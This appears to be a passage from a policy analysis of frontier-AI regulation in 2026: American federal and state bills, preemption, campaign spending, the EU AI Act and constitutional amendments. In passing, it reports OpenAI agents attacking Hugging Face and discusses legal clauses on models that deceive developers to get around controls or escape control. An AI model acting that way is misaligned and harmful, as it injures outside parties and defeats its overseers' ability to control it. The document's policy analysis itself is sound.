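Amodei is asking Congress to bind his own company, but he knows roughly where it stands in the race. He is therefore not behind a veil of uncertainty, and critics suspect he has chosen limits that suit Anthropic.

The best-known critic is David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, he calls the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a regulated industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with less than seven hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a startup with $100 million in annual sales would spend half of that on compliance.

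Sacks has been making this argument for more than a year. In August 2026 he compared federal testing to a "DMV for AI," with models waiting in line like drivers for a license, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a subtler version of this argument that does not depend on anyone lying. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the stores were closed. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns, but argues that the resulting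 law still raises costs for small rivals. It adds that the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, which gives the leaders a reason to want protection from competition.

How much of this applies to Amodei's plan depends on which companies the law covers. He says it is aimed at frontier companies. But Hot Air quotes a critic who found that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use around 10²⁷. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If a run of 10²⁷ operations cost $1 billion, one of 10²⁵ would cost around $10 million, which many startups could afford. A threshold that low would give Sacks a good case. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them, but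 that is an argument for covering small companies, which Amodei says he doesn't want to do.

The speed limit is much less vulnerable to the fixed-cost argument. A startup whose models trail the leaders would rarely trigger the wait, and a company gives up more by obeying it the better its newest model is. If Anthropic is ahead, it would give up the most. If it has fallen behind, a wait would help it catch up, and some critics think its voluntary six-week delay was really a missed deadline. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei says the delay is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

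Two other features of the plan are hard to explain as self-dealing. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for immunity and a single national rule.

Hot Air also complains that the law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and says one Chinese model ranks just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a capability index. If so, the law would weaken Anthropic against some of its closest competitors, which would make it a poor way to capture a market. Hot Air replies that Anthropic wants to shut foreign models out of the West as well. Amodei does support tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China.

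Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability would spare startups the cost of audits. But it has the problem that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles identified, because a developer that underestimates the danger will also underestimate its future legal bills. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

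The most damaging evidence against Anthropic concerns its lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, said online and in Common Dreams that he agreed with many of the essay's proposals but thought the company should be judged by its actions. According to Bullock, the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's fifth principle. But Anthropic also supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which bind it.

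Bullock proposes testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking the company to support it publicly. Until that happens, the essay is little evidence that Anthropic would back such a law. Amodei has promised to make passing one a top priority.

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the first three principles would constrain companies. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as the real one, so companies may well treat a federal risk report as paperwork. He adds that companies have given their embedded evaluators slightly less access than employees have, because they want to protect trade secrets. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies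 carry on as before with official permission.

### A ban with a pause attached

Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two kinds of system that the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government.

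The first definition sets a lower bar than the bill's name suggests. It would cover artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day the bill was announced that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as that. The sponsors' wording could therefore make a product already on sale illegal and require the new agency to supervise its destruction. A court or agency could avoid that result by reading "broad range" very strictly, the kind of reinterpretation that worried de Jasay. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be hard to prove in court that a system meets it, because no one should test whether a system can overthrow a government.

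The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and review procedures. AI companies would then press Congress to fund the agency and confirm its leaders quickly, because every month of delay would cost them money. Regulated companies normally gain from delay, since they can operate freely until the rules are ready.

That pressure could be considerable. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the bureau took a year to open, and the Senate took two more years to confirm its first director. An equally slow start here would stop frontier development for three years. Opponents of AI could also turn a temporary pause into a lasting one by blocking nominees. And if the whole industry were pressing for rules, the agency might hurry and write weak ones.

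The penalties are the most severe in any proposal so far. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

In the test q × P + R ≥ G, dissolution makes the penalty, P, about as large as it can be. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at its stock-market debut at about $1.5 trillion. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected loss would be $150 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. But a government might not dissolve a company that millions of customers and much of the stock market depended on. If executives thought there was only a 2 percent chance that officials would follow through, the expected loss would fall to $3 billion, and executives might accept that risk for an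 enormous prize.

The prison term is probably the more believable threat. Prosecuting an engineer does not disrupt the economy, and an engineer receives only a small part of what the company would gain. Engineers would also have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas their company could pay a fine for them.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced his bill on September 8 with cross-party support. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to lead efforts toward an international agreement banning it everywhere. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls the bill the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence, though he is not a neutral judge because he runs ControlAI, the nonprofit behind it.

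The duty to seek an agreement matters because a British ban would do little by itself. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could move the forbidden research to California, and the other leading developers are American or Chinese. The ban's supporters hope that Britain would set an example.

In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, more than 70 parliamentarians urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the ControlAI bill. Backbench bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. By late November Burnham was calling for a global pact to keep AI under human control, a much vaguer proposal than a ban.

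### How long a permanent ban lasts

Sanders called for a "permanent" ban, but in a statute the word means only that the law has no expiry date. One legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next, as Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. Even if the law included a clause forbidding repeal, the next Congress could repeal that clause too. In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament could lift Sobel's ban.

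Opponents of a ban on superintelligence need to repeal it only once, so even a small annual chance of repeal adds up. If that chance were 3 percent a year, the ban would have about a 54 percent chance of lasting 20 years. At 1 percent a year, it would have about an 82 percent chance. Repealing the ban would also be worse than repealing most laws, because Congress can restore a tax after a bad year but may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence.

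Some ordinary statutes do last, however. Since 1996 the Dickey–Wicker Amendment has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. It is weakly entrenched, because it lapses unless Congress puts it into a spending bill every year, but Congress has done so for three decades. In 1999, though, government lawyers interpreted it to allow funding for research on stem cells taken from embryos, as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryos.

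Once a ban passed, 41 senators could protect it by refusing to end debate on a repeal. An agency can also defend the law that created it, because its staff know the subject, collect evidence of violations and have careers that depend on the mission. But opponents can weaken an agency without repealing anything. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff to stop work, and Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Sanders–Casar bill could guard against this by bringing the pause back automatically if the agency stopped functioning, so that defunding the agency would hurt the industry.

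Beneficiaries probably matter most to whether a law lasts. In 2017, Senate Republicans tried to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 health insurance law, but lost the vote 49 to 51, after about 20 million people had gained coverage. By contrast, Congress repealed a Medicare expansion in 1989, 17 months after the president signed it, because better-off retirees who had to pay for it protested.

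A ban on superintelligence resembles the Medicare expansion more than the insurance law. It might benefit everybody by preventing a catastrophe, but nobody could point to the benefit, and the people who lose from it are few, rich and well organized. Amodei's speed limit would have better-placed defenders, because a company that has to wait 90 days wants its rivals to wait too. If the limit also kept out some new competitors, the leading companies would defend it even more strongly. The features that expose a law to the charge of capture may therefore also help it survive, just as lenders who profited from the English settlement after 1688 helped to sustain it. But such defenders might protect only the parts of the law that suit them and let the rest decay.

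Treaties make laws harder to repeal, because other countries can object or retaliate. Britain suspended hanging for murder in 1965 for a five-year trial and made the change permanent in 1969. Parliament could have restored the death penalty by a simple majority, and for decades most of the public wanted it to, but members rejected every attempt. Britain later ratified European agreements that forbid the penalty, which made restoring it even harder. Both superintelligence bills include a duty to seek international agreements, which may be their most durable part.

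### Counting votes in the new Congress

A recount in Minnesota has raised the Democrats' House total to 260, their highest in more than 30 years, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). They still have 56 Senate seats. Two House races in Louisiana go to runoffs on December 12, and CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* says Republicans are favored in both. The table assumes that Republicans win both, for a total of 175 House seats, and that every member votes.

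| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 | 10 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 | 17 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 | 56 of 175 |

An override is harder in the Senate, where it needs a quarter of the Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House. Republican absences help less than yes votes, because an override takes two-thirds of the members voting. If all 56 Democratic senators voted to override, it would take either 11 Republicans voting yes or 16 staying away.

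Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He names three Republican senators who have led on the issue, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. With a united Democratic caucus they would make 59 votes, and he guesses that others are quietly sympathetic. He thinks overriding a veto would be pretty hard at current levels of concern, unless Congress weakened the rules until they were not especially useful.

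Those counts are for a bill that every Democrat supports. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the work of some of the country's most valuable companies, and Axios reported in September that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. A 90-day wait would lose fewer Democratic votes, and the companies that asked for it would find it awkward to oppose.

Wiblin describes several ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures that already have bipartisan support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. It could add AI provisions to the annual defense bill or to government funding bills, which are hard for a president to veto. The Senate could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI differ sharply from its own, and both chambers could question company staff under oath. A speed limit in a must-pass bill is the most interesting option, but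 a provision in an annual spending bill would need renewing every year, as the embryo rule does.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the 2026 campaign. The totals in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
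| Main backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races then uncalled |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. The Intercept's analysis, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI groups went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future did badly in the contested races where it spent the most. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina after two committees tied to the network spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

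The two networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side, which suggests that other factors decided the race. The race may still have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

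Public First had more success with two other candidates who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Both won House seats. They may help the cause beyond their two votes, because few members of Congress have drafted a law on AI.

The donations also affect how far to trust companies that ask for limits. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November 30 essay, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Yet *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he and his wife gave $50 million in the same election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. He also helped fund the main network opposing strict rules, though in September he backed out of giving it another $25 million, so he may have changed his mind. Anthropic's donations were consistent with its essays,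 but the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, in which companies that profit from regulation support it alongside people who favor it on principle, would also predict that.

AI money was also small compared with other spending. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million. The Straits Times' *US midterms* concludes that most of the biggest spenders got little in return.

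### What voters want

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Wiblin cites surveys in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. By his figures, 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

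An override needs only a quarter of Republican senators, so it would be easy if they voted the way their voters answer polls. But these polls ask about safety rules in general, and a person who favors rules may not favor closing a company or pausing research for three years. Wiblin himself ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash against Republicans. Voters angry about data centers may care more about electricity prices than about recursive self-improvement. A senator who votes to override Trump's veto risks a challenge in the next Republican primary, and it is often safer to oppose a cause that is popular but not a top priority for voters.

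Wiblin expects the count to change only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. He thinks politicians will then rally around a message as simple as "ban superintelligence," and that many of those writing the law will know little about AI. He therefore wants supporters to draft good legislation now. Whatever Congress passes then would be hard to correct, because an amendment would also need 60 senators, and the alarm would have faded.

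## Who may make the rules: federal preemption and the EU AI Act

Congress had not limited frontier AI by December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on it. One federal statute could override all three and stop every state legislature from passing more. This is called preemption, when a higher government's law displaces the laws of the governments beneath it.

Preemption is a rule about who makes rules, so it belongs at the constitutional level, yet Congress can adopt it by the same vote as any other law. Congress could repeal it the following year, but California's legislators would have to persuade both chambers of Congress and the president to repeal it. For the states, an ordinary federal law is therefore far more entrenched than any law of their own.

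The European Union settled the same question in 2024 with the AI Act, a single regulation that covers 27 countries and that none of them can amend alone.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must:

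- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, with a summary of the risks they assessed
- send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

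SB 53 has each developer write its own safety standard and does not set a required level of safety. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so an incident like that would count mainly under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

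New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the release ban, the audits and the section protecting whistleblowers, among other provisions. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, before the release ban had taken effect. The ban was the only rule in either state's law that could have stopped a release.

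The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely copies California's but is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and according to the text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write more reporting rules, so the act could become stronger without another vote.

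### Three ways to displace a state law

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, with nothing to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes a second attempt that November, which also failed.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Instead, in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under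 which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The pressure may have worked even where the legal theory was weak. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Colorado's governor had disliked the law from the start, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

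Utah is a clearer case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill much like SB 53, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so opposing the White House did him no obvious harm.

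In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and it defined development as whatever a developer does before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. Both the preemption and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the three-year preemption.

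### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a narrower trade, in which states could impose no new duties on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or openness about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue that the existing laws survive.

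The federal duties would be stronger than any the states had kept. Large developers would face annual audits, and the very largest would also need an independent verifier to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law has such a standard. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if no one was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. State attorneys general could help enforce the law, which matters if a later administration loses interest in it.

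The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and ignoring such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This limit might not have prevented the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because Commerce gave a different reason for it.

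A less obvious weakness of the bill is that the new official in charge could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, models that once needed more than 10²⁶ operations could fall below that threshold and outside the law. Without a power to lower it, only Congress could bring them back under the law, and the states could not step in.

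### One national standard or a federal floor

On November 19, two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a revised outline. It replaces the bill's ceiling on state law with "floor preemption," which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

Suppose Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A federal ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a federal floor would leave it in place, and a developer operating nationwide would in practice report everything within 72 hours. Whole laws are harder to compare than deadlines, because New York's law has the shorter deadline but the federal bill covers more kinds of incident. New York would keep its deadline if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but might lose it if they compared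 the laws as a whole.

The industry argues for one standard on the basis of cost. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel on December 1 that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the revenue figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

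Those numbers are weak evidence about the burden on frontier developers. Few of the 131 laws concern frontier safety, and California's and New York's are so similar that Cooley thinks one compliance program could largely cover both. Both laws' duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they put little burden on small businesses.

Frontier companies have a better reason to want preemption. If each of the 50 states independently had a 3 percent chance of passing a strict frontier law in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 78 percent. Congress, with the same 3 percent chance, would pass such a law about once in 33 years. A company that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so it would much rather deal with Congress alone. In reality, states copy one another and large states matter more than small ones, but the general point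 should hold.

Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" and told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Buchanan and Tullock's framework supports that exception. A disaster caused by a model built in Texas would harm New Yorkers who had no vote on Texas law, and a strict California law affects customers in Ohio who had no vote on it. Frontier safety is therefore one of the stronger cases for a national rule, provided that rule exists and works. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without putting a national one in place.

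Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Federal law would then override a state law only where a company could not obey both. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill also preempted state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so the idea has had support in both parties.

Politicians' positions on preemption have tended to follow their power. In July, when Republicans ran the House, Trahan praised the bill in a press release for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By late November her party had won both chambers and could offer Republicans less. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation may also have changed her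 mind. State legislators want to keep control of a subject that brings them national attention. A preemption law without strong federal duties would help the White House protect its freedom to deal with each company as it likes.

The Democratic House can now block any bill that preempts state laws, and Trump can veto any bill that preserves them. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that the executive order, the litigation task force and the FTC's statements all survive the election, because none of them needed Congress. If neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force. The difficulty of passing a federal statute has kept Congress from limiting AI, but it has also protected the limits that the states adopted.

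### The EU's rules for the largest models

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The rules for general-purpose models matter most for frontier developers, and they apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate others. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes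 sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

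| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Not passed | In force |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No | No | Yes, by emergency order | Yes |
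| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million per violation | $10 million per violation per day | 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion, or roughly 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. In the test q × P + R ≥ G, the EU AI Act has by far the largest penalty (P) of any law in force.

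The chance of detection, q, is less impressive. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to them. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Thirty-six people may be enough to check the documents of a dozen developers, but probably not to test every major release, since Google alone released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

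### How Brussels amended its own law

Changing the AI Act is harder than changing an American state law. Only the Commission can propose an amendment, which then needs a majority in the European Parliament and approval from the Council, where national ministers sit. Approval in the Council normally takes 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Any four governments representing more than 35 percent can block a change, so Germany, France and Italy could do it with any one other country.

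The Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI in November 2025. At that time, the rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026. Those rules cover AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, for example, and AI inside products such as medical devices. They would have started on time if the three institutions had failed to agree on the omnibus. The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to start.

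| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

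The harder procedure did not prevent a delay of 12 to 16 months to the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their regulators. Because all three institutions accepted the delay, their vetoes did not protect the rules, as Stasavage's argument would predict.

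The procedure only partly explains why the duties on frontier models came through intact, because the Commission never proposed to weaken them. Its own AI Office enforces those duties, so weakening them would have reduced the Commission's power, and the omnibus gave the office more. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new powers to inspect companies and to charge up to 5 percent of average daily revenue while a violation continues, mainly for systems that run on a company's own model or inside very large platforms. The frontier duties also bind mostly American companies, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers in every member country, who can complain to their own governments. Nobody has yet tested whether the model duties would survive a serious attempt to repeal them.

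The procedure did restrain the Commission on other points. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead, so the Commission could not decide when the rules would start. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) describes two more changes. Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. The legislators also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, which the Commission had tried to loosen.

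The European procedure looks stronger than New York's. New York removed its ban on dangerous releases in 98 days, and needed only the agreement of the governor and two legislative chambers. The European procedure took 250 days and left the frontier duties unchanged.

Durable rules also preserve mistakes. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gained time. If she is right, the Act might be better by now had it been easier to amend.

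The Commission can also soften the model duties without a full amendment. It can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects, and it decides which companies to investigate. Another postponement is the more likely danger for the high-risk rules, though Legal 500 advises companies not to count on one. If a second omnibus took as long as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027 to move the December date.

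## Technology limits written into constitutions

A constitution is normally the hardest law in a country to change, but as of December 2026 none appears to limit the development of advanced AI. Even the "permanent" ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed is an ordinary bill (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed a number of constitutional amendments about AI, but most concern rights that a machine might one day claim.

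### Amendments about AI

In March 2026 a bipartisan group of Minnesota lawmakers introduced SF 4114, which would have asked voters that November to amend the state constitution's guarantee of free speech. The bill would have added one sentence, under which the right to speak, write and publish "does not apply to artificial intelligence" (Minnesota Legislature, *SF 4114*, 2026).

The sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, had in mind a lawsuit that blamed a Character.AI chatbot for a Florida teenager's suicide. The company claimed First Amendment protection for the chatbot's output. A federal court rejected the claim and the parties later settled, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026). John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that AI is a tool and that the people who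 use it keep their rights. The new sentence would leave unclear whether an essay somebody wrote with AI still counted as that person's speech.

The amendment would probably have done less than either side suggested, because a state cannot remove federal First Amendment protection. It would have removed one legal argument against regulating AI but would not have regulated anything itself. In late June, after the legislature had adjourned, LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4114* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's introduction, so the amendment almost certainly never reached the ballot.

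In December 2025 the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck drafted an amendment to the US Constitution, the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood." Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) prints its four clauses. The amendment would bar AI systems from being legal persons, holding civil rights, suing or being sued. The fourth clause protects the use of AI for commerce, science, education, defense and any other lawful purpose, so a company could build a superintelligence without violating the amendment as long as nobody gave it rights. The second clause leaves corporations their legal personhood, so an AI system that ran a company might in practice use the company's rights.

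Beck's draft amendment would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 states. States can do much the same thing more easily by ordinary statute, as Idaho and Utah already have by denying AI legal personhood. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes similar bills elsewhere. Some supporters of these bills worry less about robots voting than about companies blaming an AI "person" for harm the companies caused.

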